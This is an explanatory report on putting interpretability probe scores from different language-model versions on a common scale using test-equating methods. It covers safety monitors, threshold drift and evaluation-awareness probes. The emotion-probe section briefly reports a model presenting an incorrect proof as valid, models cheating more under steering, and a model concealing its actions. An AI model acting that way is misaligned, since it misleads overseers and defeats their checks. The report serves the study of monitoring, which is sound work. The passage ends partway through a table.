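# Putting interpretability probe scores from different model versions on a common scale

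## Probe scores and test equating: the basic ideas

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of a text from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes that text. The property, called a construct in testing, might be that a request is harmful, that a statement is false, or that the model is facing a test rather than a real user. The probe gives each input one number, the probe score, and a higher score should mean more of the property. Developers use probes to flag problems in deployed systems because probes take little compute. Researchers use them to study what a model represents but doesn't state in its output.

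A probe's scores are specific to the model whose activations it was trained on, and developers often create new versions of a model by fine-tuning it, saving checkpoints during training, distilling it into a successor or replacing it with a new release. If a prompt scores 1.2 in one version and 2.0 in the next, the later version may represent the property more strongly, or the scale of the scores may have changed. Examiners face a similar problem when they write a new set of questions for an existing exam, and they have developed methods, known as test equating, to make scores from different sets comparable.

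No published study appears to have applied equating to probe scores. The closest work is *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which uses score equating to place results from different AI benchmarks on a shared ability scale, but those results measure models' answers rather than what happens inside the models. This report therefore combines the separate literatures on probes and test equating, and any claim about the combination without a named source has no experimental support.

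### How a linear probe works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The running sum is called the residual stream, and most probes take their activations from it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) worked with models that have between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers per token.

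Whoever builds the probe has to pick a layer. Tsatsos tried every layer and kept the one whose activations best separated safe from unsafe training prompts. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the chosen layer ranged from layer 12 to layer 23, depending on which prompts he held out.

A prompt has many tokens but the probe takes a single vector, so the builder must also decide how to pool the token vectors. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens, while Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses only the final token. The choice can matter a lot. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that a linear probe averaging over all tokens missed about 14% of short cyberattack prompts but 99% of attacks embedded in very long prompts full of code, because the harmful passage contributes so little to the average.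 Some of their better designs instead take a maximum over tokens or over short windows.

Call the pooled vector *h*. A linear probe multiplies each of its entries by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is the offset and *s* is the probe score. The weights come from labelled examples, in one of two common ways.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and fits *w* and *b* so that *p* is high on examples with the property and low on examples without it. Each positive example adds −log *p* to the loss and each negative one adds −log(1 − *p*). The fitting procedure minimises the total, usually with a penalty on large weights. The score is then the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 1.2 to about 77% and 2.0 to about 88%. These percentages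 depend on the mix of examples in the training set, so the same prompt can get a different percentage if the mix changes.

The other recipe is difference of means. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes it for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researcher averages the activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, does the same for prompts that read like ordinary use, and subtracts one average from the other to get *w*. This gives a direction but no natural unit or zero. Some researchers rescale the direction to length one and others do not, and the offset is a matter of convention.

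The geometry is the same either way. The score can also be written as |*w*| |*h*| cos φ + *b*, where the bars denote length and φ is the angle between the activation *h* and the weights *w*. Only the component of the activation along *w* affects the score, so moving the activation any distance at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged.

### Order, threshold and level

People who compare probes across model versions may be comparing any of three things, and agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the others.

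Probe scores are most often judged by how well they order examples. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three benign prompts score −1.0, 0.2 and 0.9, and three harmful ones score 0.7, 1.6 and 2.4. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Adding 0.8 to all six scores leaves the AUROC unchanged because it depends only on the ranking.

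A deployed monitor, however, compares each score with a threshold to decide whether to raise an alarm, rather than ranking prompts. For the six scores above, a threshold of 1.1 catches two of the three harmful prompts and flags no benign ones. After the shift of 0.8, the same threshold catches all three harmful prompts but also flags a benign one. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on public models. In the worst of their 18 comparisons, the share of benign prompts flagged at the same threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

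The remaining quantity is the level of the score, meaning the number itself. Anyone who cites higher scores as evidence that a new release is more aware of being tested than the old one is comparing levels. This claim is the hardest to support, since the zero and the unit of the scale must mean the same thing in both versions. An unchanged AUROC provides no support for it. Unchanged alarm rates provide little, because they concern one point on the scale and a developer can restore them by moving the threshold.

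### From 1.2 to 2.0

To score a second model version, researchers can train a probe on the first version and apply it unchanged to the second (a frozen probe), or train a new probe on each version using the same procedure (a refitted probe).

Using a frozen probe assumes that the representation it reads stays stable while the model around it changes, which Duan calls an "implicit contract". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is a typical example. It applies ten linear probes from a base model to a modified version of that model, keeping the layer that worked best on the base. The assumption generally fails between unrelated models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 have the same number of layers and the same width, so a probe for one will run on the other without an error message. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring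 Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes transferred this way average an AUROC of 48.0 on trivia tasks, where guessing scores 50, compared with 96.6 for probes on their own model.

Refitting avoids that failure but gives up the fixed ruler, since every new fit chooses its own zero and its own unit.

For the prompt whose score goes from 1.2 to 2.0, suppose *w* has length 1, the activation has length 10, the cosine between them is 0.2, and *b* is −0.8. The first score is then 10 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 1.2. At least five changes could raise it to 2.0.

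| Cause | What changes | New score |
|---|---|---|
| More of the property | The activation gains 0.8 along *w* | (2.0 + 0.8) − 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Rotated direction | The cosine rises from 0.20 to 0.28 | 10 × 0.28 − 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Longer activations | The length grows from 10 to 14 | 14 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Moved offset | *b* rises from −0.8 to 0 | 10 × 0.2 − 0 = 2.0 |
| Refitted probe with a different scale | *w* and *b* both grow by a factor of 5/3 | 5/3 × (2.0 − 0.8) = 2.0 |

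A reader of the scores usually has in mind only the change in the first row. The table shows algebra, not measurements, but each of the other rows has a plausible mechanism.

Rotation happens when an update turns the direction along which the model stores the property. Tsatsos found turns of 17° to 35° between base models and their distilled or instruction-tuned successors. In the worked example, a turn of less than five degrees is enough to change the score a lot, because the activation is almost at right angles to *w*. If the probe pointed exactly along the old direction, rotation alone would lower the scores of positive prompts. Their scores can rise only if the probe was somewhat misaligned before the update, or if the rotation brings another feature, such as formal wording, into line with *w*.

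Activation length is a property of the whole model and can change for reasons unrelated to any one construct. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, note that residual-stream scales "vary substantially over pretraining". When they add a vector to a model's activations to push it towards a trait, they set the vector's length as a fraction of the average activation length, so that settings are comparable across checkpoints.

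A frozen probe's offset is fixed, but a model update can add the same vector to every activation. If that vector has a component of 0.8 along *w*, every score rises by 0.8, just as it would if the offset had increased by that amount. With a refitted logistic probe, the shift may come from a change in the training mix. Raising the ratio of positive to negative examples by a factor of 2.2 raises every score by about log 2.2, or 0.8, even if the model stays the same.

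The scale of a refitted probe depends on how strongly the fitting procedure penalises large weights and how cleanly the new version's activations separate the two classes of training examples. When the classes overlap less, logistic regression produces larger weights, which spread out all the scores. A model that distinguishes tests from ordinary use more sharply will therefore tend to produce more extreme scores in both directions, even if its average score has not changed.

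Comparing scores on many prompts helps distinguish some of these explanations. In the example, a moved offset turns every score *s* into *s* + 0.8, longer activations turn it into 1.4*s* + 0.32, and a stretched refit turns it into 1.67*s*. All three are increasing linear functions, so they leave AUROC unchanged, and a plot of new scores against old would show which one applies. Rotation scatters the points and changes their order. But a real change in the model, in which it treats every prompt as slightly more test-like than the earlier version did, can also add 0.8 to every score. Distinguishing such a uniform rise in the construct from a moved offset requires evidence from outside the scores about which prompts should not have changed, however many prompts are scored.

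### Who needs comparable readings

For a developer with a monitor in production, the practical concern is the threshold. Work by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the misuse probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. They choose the threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. One of their designs uses two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one are treated as attacks, and a slower, more expensive language model decides the rest. If an update shifts the scores, it changes the error rates and also the cost, because a different number of prompts goes to the language model.

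Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor at another developer, Reflection AI, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The monitor's last step is again a weighted sum plus an offset, computed at every token. They set the alert threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces, and at that threshold the monitor detects 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set. Both percentages hold for the model on which they calibrated the threshold.

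A developer in this position can do without a common scale if necessary. After each update, Shire and Kim used a stored collection of benign prompts to reset the threshold, which returned the false-alarm rate to its target. In test-equating terms, this converts between two score scales at a single point.

Researchers who follow a trait through training or across releases want scores that are comparable along the whole scale. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" from 17 pretraining checkpoints of one model, and the direction at the earliest usable checkpoint had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final one. Projections onto these two directions are readings from two rather different instruments. According to Noël, researchers studying evaluation awareness report one number per model and correlate it with model size. That number is a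 form of AUROC, so it measures how well a model's activations separate two sets of prompts. A larger model may separate them better without representing any single prompt as more test-like than a smaller model does, so a claim that larger models are "more aware" treats a result about the order of scores within each model as a result about their level.

### Equating exam scores

Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, introduces equating with two students who apply for the same scholarship after taking an admissions test on different dates. For security, each date had a different set of questions, called a form. The student with the higher score may have had the easier form. Averages have the same problem. If the mean on a 40-question test rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, with a new form each year, the students may be better, the questions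 may be easier, or both may be true. We can't tell which from the two means alone, just as we can't from 1.2 and 2.0.

Equating estimates how much the forms differ in difficulty and adjusts the scores accordingly. In Kolen's simplest illustration, Form 2 is one point easier than Form 1 at every score, so a 29 on Form 2 reflects the same achievement as a 28 on Form 1. If the testing programme reports a 28 on Form 1 as a scaled score of 14, it also reports a 29 on Form 2 as 14. A third form that is one point easier than Form 2 can be linked in the same way, so a 30 on it is also reported as 14. Real conversions are rarely this uniform, and a form may be easier than another at the bottom of the scale and harder at the top.

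Kolen points out two problems with rescaling each sitting of a test to the same average, say 50. A candidate gains by sitting the test alongside weaker candidates, and any trend in average achievement disappears because every sitting has the same average. Refitted probes have a similar problem. When logistic regression fits an unpenalised offset, the average predicted probability over the training examples must equal the share of positives among them, whichever model version the probe is fitted to. Two versions with refitted probes and the same balanced training set will therefore both average 50% on it. If the property rose uniformly between the versions, the change in offset would cancel the rise, and the scores would not show it.

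Linking is the general term for converting scores on one instrument into scores on another, and equating is the strictest kind. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, reserves the word "equating" for forms of the same test that are built and given in the same way, and whose converted scores are interchangeable for any purpose. It should then make no difference to anyone which form they took. Weaker links make scales comparable for a particular group of people, or predict one score from another, without making the scores interchangeable. Moses lists six requirements for equating, the first being that both forms measure the same construct. Equating corrects for differences in difficulty but not for differences in content.

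Test equating goes back to the First World War, when the designers of the US Army's Alpha intelligence test randomly assigned questions to several forms to prevent cheating, then checked that the forms were about equally hard. In *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) consider equating essential for any testing programme that continually issues new editions and expects their scores to keep the same meaning. They also warn that an error in the conversion can affect every examinee's score.

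Examiners use three standard designs to collect data that let them separate the difficulty of the forms from the ability of the people taking them.

In the single-group design, the same examinees take both forms, so if they average 72 on Form 1 and 77 on Form 2, Form 2 is five points easier. The design needs relatively few examinees, but it doubles the testing time, and tiredness or practice can distort the second result. Examiners therefore give half the group Form 1 first and the other half Form 2 first.

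The random-groups design gives each examinee only one form. Invigilators alternate the forms along the rows, which produces two groups of nearly equal ability, so any large difference between the groups' average scores again reflects a difference between the forms. This design needs more examinees to reach the same precision because no one takes both forms.

The third design is for groups that may differ in ability, such as the candidates of two different years. Both forms contain some shared questions, called anchor items, and performance on those shows how the groups compare. Kolen gives an example with the same two averages as before, 72 for Group A on Form 1 and 77 for Group B on Form 2, each out of 100. On 20 shared questions, Group A gets 65% right and Group B 75%. Group B is apparently ten percentage points stronger but did only five points better on its own form, so Form 2 looks five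 points harder, whereas the same averages made it look five points easier when one group took both forms.

Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification and adds that a proper method might even reverse the conclusion. The SAT, the American college admissions test, nonetheless adopted anchor equating in 1941 and did not switch to random groups until its 2016 redesign. Anchor equating is attractive because each group needs to take only one form, but it requires assumptions about how each group would have done on the other form. These assumptions hold only if the shared questions represent the whole test and are equally hard for test takers of equal ability in either group.

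## What plays the examinee, the item and the test form

Before researchers can use any of these designs with probe scores, they have to decide what to treat as the examinee. This choice has been easier in other fields. In *Linking Scores From Multiple Instruments*, Dorans applies the rules of equating to health questionnaires, with questions in place of items, instruments in place of tests and respondents in place of examinees. A questionnaire plainly measures the patient who fills it in. A probe study, however, has prompts, probes and model versions, and either the prompts or the model versions could be the examinees. Equating removes differences between forms and keeps differences between examinees, so this choice determines which differences remain in the scores.

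### What equating requires

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, set five requirements for a conversion between two tests to count as equating:

- Same construct: both tests measure the same property.
- Equal reliability: the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between examinees, and not from chance, is the same for both tests.
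- Symmetry: the conversion from test Y to test X is the exact inverse of the conversion from X to Y.
- Equity: it makes no difference to any examinee which test they take.
- Population invariance: the conversion comes out the same whichever group of examinees supplies the data.

Most of the list comes from a 1980 book by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critical commentary, says that equal reliability does not come from Lord and considers it "more of a convenience than a requirement". The sixth requirement in Moses's newer list is equal conditions of measurement, such as the same instructions, timing and scoring procedure. Moses treats all six as aspirations that real tests seldom fully meet.

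The symmetry requirement rules out regression, which many researchers would try first. Suppose the scores from two model versions have the same mean and spread and correlate at 0.8. If a prompt scores 2 standard deviations above average in one version, regression predicts 1.6 in the other, and a second regression in the opposite direction turns 1.6 into 1.28. An equating function would convert 2 to 2 in both directions.

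Equity is the hardest requirement to meet. At every true level of the property, the converted scores from one form must have the same distribution as the scores on the other. Take two forms with a pass mark of 80%, one with 10 questions and one with 40, all equally hard. A candidate with a 0.7 chance of answering each question correctly passes the short form 38% of the time but the long one only 11% of the time, because luck averages out over more questions. A stronger candidate, with a 0.9 chance on each question, passes the short form 93% of the time and the long one 98%. The weaker candidate is therefore better off with the short form, and the stronger one with the long form. Raising the short form's pass mark to nine out of ten doesn't fix this, because the weaker candidate still passes it more often (15%) than the long form, while the stronger candidate's chance of passing it falls to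 74%.

Lord proved that observed scores can satisfy equity only if they contain no error or the two forms are strictly parallel, meaning that the people taking them can't tell them apart. Real scores always contain error, and parallel forms need no conversion. People therefore sometimes say that equating is "either impossible or unnecessary" (Brennan, 2010, *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating*).

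Examiners still equate forms, but they accept weaker versions of equity. First-order equity holds if each examinee's average score, after conversion, is the same on either form. Second-order equity requires the variance around that average to be the same too. The 10-question and 40-question forms, scored as percentages, meet the first condition but not the second. Brennan shows that a linear conversion of observed scores achieves first-order equity if the forms are equally reliable, and second-order equity too if the error variance is also the same at every true level.

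His formulas imply that if the old probe has a reliability of 0.9 and the new one 0.8, the converted new scores understate true differences by about 6% and have twice the error variance of the old ones. More benign prompts would then cross a high alarm threshold by chance. Curved conversions generally achieve neither kind of equity, but they come closer as reliability rises, so Moses asks for reliability that is high as well as equal.

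*Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited* (van der Linden, 2019) identifies an incorrect statistical assumption in the proof of Lord's theorem, published nearly forty years earlier. The theorem still holds after the correction, but relaxing the problem slightly gives the opposite result, that examiners can always equate two forms that measure the same ability, whatever their length or reliability. In earlier work, van der Linden let the conversion vary with the examinee's ability. Moses objects that such conversions probably violate population invariance and the principle of scoring everyone by the same rule. Both still require the two forms to measure the same thing, which is the hardest condition to establish for probes.

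### Prompts as examinees

The simplest assignment treats each prompt as an examinee and each model version, together with its probe, as a test form. Researchers run the same prompt through the old and new versions and compare the two scores. This is a single-group design without the usual problems of fatigue, practice and order, because running a prompt through one model has no effect on the other. Prompts are also plentiful, and with 1,000 of them researchers can estimate the standard deviation of the scores, on which a linear conversion depends, to within roughly 2%.

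Several of the requirements can be tested here. Moses points out that the single-group design yields a correlation between the two forms, a direct check on construct and reliability if the measurement conditions are equal. If the two probes have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and read the same property, their scores should correlate at about 0.85, the square root of 0.9 × 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.6 would imply that the true scores correlate at only 0.71, too low for a single construct.

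To check population invariance, researchers can fit the conversion separately on, say, coding prompts and medical prompts and compare the results. Dorans and Holland devised a root-mean-square measure of how far such conversions diverge. They note that a link between tests that aren't equatable can vary from one population to another, so a large divergence suggests that the two probes are not interchangeable. Symmetry holds as long as researchers use equating rather than regression. Equity is harder to check because it concerns the spread of scores at a single true level, which researchers could estimate only from several versions of each prompt, such as paraphrases.

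Equal conditions require the same rule for selecting layers, the same pooling over tokens and the same text around the prompt. A new release with a different system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message) does not meet the last requirement.

The analogy is weakest in how the forms are made. Examiners write two forms of an exam to one specification, but nobody trains a new model version so that its activations will match the old one's. A closer parallel may be the link between the SAT and the ACT, a rival test with a different specification. Dorans explains that testing organisations calculate this link in the same way as an equating but call it a concordance. Colleges can use a concordance to line up their cut-off scores, but it is one of the weaker kinds of link because it depends more than equating does on who supplied the data.

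### Model versions as examinees

Asking whether a new release is more suspicious of being tested than the last one implicitly treats the model versions as the examinees. The prompts are the items, a set of prompts is a test form, and a version's average probe score over the set is its test result. *Balance of Benchmarks* assigns the roles this way for models' answers. Equating would convert scores from one set of prompts to another, which a developer might need after retiring prompts that leaked into training data.

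This assignment lets researchers make the comparison they usually want, but it leaves them with very few examinees. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had 17 checkpoints, which is unusually many. The standard deviation of 17 scores is uncertain by about 18%, and that of four scores by about 41%. Checkpoints from one training run are also closely related, so 17 of them are more like one student tested on 17 days than like 17 students. Population invariance can't be tested, because any subgroups would be too small to compare.

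Scoring is also a problem. In an exam, every candidate is scored with the same answer key. In a probe study, the key is the list of weights *w*, which refer to positions in one particular model's activations. Using a frozen probe means scoring every version with a key made for the first, while refitting the probe gives each version its own key. It is doubtful that either method meets the requirement of equal measurement conditions, even though the prompts are identical.

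### Model versions as raters

Essay marking suggests another arrangement. The prompts are again the examinees, but each model version is a rater who reads the same essays as the other raters and gives each one a mark. Some raters are more lenient than others, and the aim is to make the marks comparable whoever gave them. The data are as plentiful as with prompts as examinees, and the arrangement extends easily from two versions to many. Each score is the sum of three parts:

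score = level of the prompt + leniency of the version + remainder

Suppose three versions, from oldest to newest, give the same prompts average scores of 0, 0.8 and 0.5. The second version is 0.8 more lenient than the oldest, and the newest is 0.5 more lenient. A prompt that scores 1.0 in the oldest version should therefore score about 1.8 in the second and 1.5 in the newest. If it scores 2.9 in the newest, leniency doesn't explain the extra 1.4. That difference is specific to the prompt, which a researcher could then read.

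Equity now means an essay's mark shouldn't depend on who marks it. The same-construct requirement means all the raters follow one marking guide, and equal reliability means no rater is much more erratic than the rest. Exam boards work towards these conditions by training their raters and dismissing the careless ones, but a developer comparing released models can do neither.

This arrangement is useful because it makes the average gap between versions an explicit quantity, the leniency, but it doesn't explain the gap. A rater who gives higher marks may be generous, or may see something in the essays that the others miss.

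### A gap of 0.8

Suppose the same 1,000 prompts have an average probe score of 0 in the old model version and 0.8 in the new one. This difference is the sum *m* + *d*, where *m* is the average change in the property itself and *d* is the shift in the readout, such as a change in its offset. The scores alone can't separate *m* from *d*.

| What happened | *m* | *d* | Observed gap | Gap after equating on these prompts |
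|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the readout moved | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only the model changed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both rose | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| They moved in opposite directions | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem: different explanations predict exactly the same data, however many prompts there are.

In exams, the single-group design avoids this problem by assuming that a student who sits both forms on one day has the same ability throughout, so *m* is zero and any gap between the scores comes from the forms. Treating prompts as examinees applies the same assumption to prompts. Equating then subtracts 0.8 from every new score, which is correct in the first row of the table but removes a real change in the second.

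Treating the versions as examinees produces the opposite error. The prompts become questions of fixed difficulty, so *d* is zero by assumption and the whole 0.8 counts as a change in the model.

Subtracting the average gap between versions can mislead when a change affects only some prompts. Suppose the readout doesn't change, and half the prompts score 1.6 higher on the new version while the other half score the same as before. The average gap is 0.8. Subtracting it makes the first half appear to rise by 0.8 and the second half appear to fall by 0.8, even though the second half's scores didn't change. The 1.6 difference between the two halves' changes is still correct.

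Whether the assumption is reasonable therefore depends on what the probe is meant to measure. A request for help making a nerve agent is as harmful after a model update as before it, because harmfulness is a property of the request. If harmfulness scores rise by 0.8 for all requests, the developer has good reason to remove the rise. A newer version may also detect harm in a coded request that the old one missed. Equating doesn't hide this improvement, because the request's score still rises relative to the others.

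A state of the model, such as suspecting that it is being tested, depends on both the prompt and the model version, so it may change between versions. Assuming that it stays the same rules out the change researchers are looking for. Equating with prompts as examinees therefore suits properties of the input, but it cannot by itself show that one version has more of some internal state than another. Showing this requires separate evidence about *m*, for example from anchor prompts, whose true level researchers have independent reason to think is constant.

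The same probe can serve both purposes, which makes the distinction easy to miss. Noël describes evaluation-awareness probes trained on prompts labeled by whether they announce an evaluation, so the labels describe the prompts. Equating is appropriate when a researcher uses such a probe to sort prompts by how much they look like tests. Using it to show that a new release is more evaluation-aware than the old one requires the additional evidence.

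Researchers usually look for deception while a model is writing its own answer. Two versions write different answers, so there is no shared text to act as the examinee. Both versions can be given the same transcript, but then at least one of them is processing words it didn't write.

### Emotion readings across Claude models

Developers already publish comparisons of this sort. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that probes for emotion concepts suggest the model represents its own circumstances less negatively than earlier Claude models do. This finding concerns a state of the model, so the model versions are the examinees.

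The probes follow a method that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, developed on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters experiencing that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. They also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes influenced the readings. This produces a difference-of-means probe for each emotion. The method implies that Anthropic repeated the procedure on each model, in which case the comparison uses refitted probes.

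Anthropic wrote 450 questions about the model's situation, such as "How do you feel about this conversation ending?". The researchers took readings at the last token before the model's response and grouped them into six clusters, including sadness, joy and fear. They subtracted the readings on simple factual questions to set the zero point, and compared the results with readings on prompts where a user expresses mild distress.

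In most of the models, questions about the model's own circumstances and distressed users produced about the same profile, with more sadness and less joy than factual questions. But Mythos Preview showed clearly more sadness in response to distressed users than to questions about itself.

If the offset changes between versions, readings on factual questions shift as much as all the others, so subtracting the factual baseline cancels the change. The factual questions effectively serve as anchor prompts, on the assumption that they carry equally little emotion in every version. If a new version represented everything more cheerfully, including factual questions, the subtraction would cancel that too.

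The unit of each version's scale is still undetermined. Suppose one version scores 0.04 for sadness both on prompts about its own circumstances and on prompts about user distress, while another scores 0.02 and 0.04. If the two scales have the same unit, the second version represents its own situation as less sad than the first does. If the second version's scale runs at half the size of the first's, its scores correspond to 0.04 and 0.08 on the first's scale, so it represents its own situation as equally sad and user distress as twice as sad.

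Anthropic considered whether Mythos Preview's representations of user distress had become more negative, and added a third set of prompts consisting of high-effort tasks. These produced almost the same level of joy in Mythos Preview as the questions about its circumstances, while in the other models they produced noticeably more joy than those questions did. Anthropic concluded that the questions about circumstances had become less negative.

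This check is sensible and stronger than it may look. A change of unit multiplies every difference by the same factor, so it can't remove one difference and leave another large unless the joy and sadness scales changed separately. The rival explanation requires two changes in Mythos Preview, a more negative response to distress and a less joyful response to hard tasks, while Anthropic's requires only one. But this is an argument from simplicity, and there is still no outside evidence that either reference set kept its true level.

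Differences in readings between versions may also come from the different styles in which the models answer these questions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the reading just before a response predicts the response's emotional content. According to Anthropic, 15% of the responses from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, contain the phrase "rather than performing either distress or serene acceptance". Mythos Preview's answers are much less formulaic. A sadness probe may respond to a stock phrase about distress that the model is about to write. If so, training a later version not to use such phrases would lower its reading without any wider change in how it represents its situation. Comparing only responses without stock phrases would test this.

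Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic makes a comparison that needs no common scale. The researchers gave four Claude models pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600, let the models choose which to complete, and turned the choices into a preference rating for each task. Within each model, they correlated these ratings with the emotion readings. Preferred tasks tended to have higher arousal readings in all four models, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43, while the correlations with positive feeling ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. A correlation doesn't depend on where a scale has its zero or how large its unit is, so researchers can compare these figures across models. They can't use them to tell whether one model has a higher level of arousal than another.

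The same-construct requirement is separate, and Anthropic urges caution about it. The probes respond to emotion concepts attached to any character in the text, including the user, and they reflect the immediate context more than any lasting state. When a language model rated the emotions expressed in Mythos Preview's answers, its ratings correlated with the probe readings at 0.18 to 0.46, depending on the emotion, so the two measures are far from interchangeable.

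Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, asks whether the probes measure emotions at all. On this account, a model represents the kind of situation it is in, including how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a probe built from emotional stories will pick up part of this representation.

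Peiris takes most of the evidence from Anthropic's own results. In one episode, the model was working on a proof that was impossible to complete. The desperation reading rose while the model was stuck and fell once it settled on a trivial way out. The hope and satisfaction readings then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. The change from having no way forward to having one accounts for the whole sequence. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the desperation vector, the model cheated on tasks more often, but its writing showed no sign of desperation.

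None of this is conclusive, because the episodes also have emotional explanations, as Peiris accepts for each step on its own. The proposed test is to run the emotion probes on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic analysed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into narrower features, and found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. If the emotion readings stay flat in those episodes, the probes cannot detect the structure that matters there.

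The outcome would also affect comparisons between versions. Probe readings for sadness on text about shutdown or memory loss may reflect the situation as well as the emotion. If a developer changes how it trains a model to discuss these situations, the model may also represent them differently. If the readings then mix situation and emotion in different proportions in each version, the two probes measure different constructs, and no conversion would make their scores comparable.

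## How much of a probe score belongs to the model

A probe score depends on both the model and the choices the researcher made when building the probe. For the emotion probes above, Anthropic chose the stories, the questions about the model's situation and the token where the reading was taken. Another team could have made different choices for equally good reasons and got different scores. If choices like these account for most of the difference between two models' scores, converting one scale to the other achieves little.

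### Splitting a score into its sources

Psychologists estimate the effect of such choices with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, explains it with a hypothetical writing test where each person writes on several topics and several raters mark each essay. Each rater's score for an essay is the overall average plus seven effects: one each for the person, topic and rater, one for each pair of these (called an interaction), and one for all three, which also absorbs random error. A person × topic interaction means that some people write better about one topic and others about another.

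The researcher then estimates how much each effect varies. In Brennan's example, the variance is 0.25 for people, 0.15 for the person × topic interaction, 0.04 for person × rater and 0.12 for the three-way remainder. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is the share of the variance in people's scores that would remain with a new choice of topics and raters. With one topic and one rater, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.12), or 0.45. Averaging over three topics and two raters reduces the other three variances and raises the coefficient to 0.74.

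This calculation leaves out topic difficulty, because a hard topic lowers everyone's score equally and leaves the gaps between people unchanged. Difficulty does matter when the level of a score counts, as it does against a pass mark, so a second coefficient, Φ, treats it as error. In the example, Φ is 0.68. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for brain, heart and skin recordings, where everyone's signal may be stronger in one session than in another.

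In a probe study, the models take the place of the people. The choices are the wording of the prompts that define the probe and the items, meaning the prompts on which the researcher tests it. The score of model *m* with wording *w* on items *i* is

*X* = overall average + *m* + *w* + *i* + *mw* + *mi* + *wi* + remainder

and for an average over *k* wordings and *n* sets of items,

Eρ² = σ²(*m*) / [σ²(*m*) + σ²(*mw*)/*k* + σ²(*mi*)/*n* + σ²(remainder)/*kn*]

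Here σ² is the variance of each effect. Φ has the same form, with σ²(*w*)/*k*, σ²(*i*)/*n* and σ²(*wi*)/*kn* added to the denominator.

Repeating a measurement under unchanged conditions doesn't reveal the interactions. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated language models marking requests written by learners of English. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is full agreement), but Eρ² for a single run was only 0.74 when other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable. Similarly, a probe applied twice to the same text gives the same number, but this doesn't show whether another probe for the same property would agree with it.

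### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

Noël applied this analysis to evaluation-awareness probes. The difference-of-means recipe doesn't specify the wording of its two sets of prompts. Noël wrote six announcements of a test, such as a supervised trial or a benchmark, and six descriptions of ordinary use, such as a private chat or a production service. Pairing each announcement with each description gives 36 wordings, all used with the same task text.

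Each wording produces one probe direction per layer in each model. Noël tested these directions on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark that labels each prompt as testing or deployment. He recorded how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer, so a value of 0.19 means an AUROC of 0.69, or 0.31 if the direction points the other way. The main comparison covers four sizes of Qwen2.5. The three wordings below use the same announcement of a supervised trial and differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

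| Ordinary use described as | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

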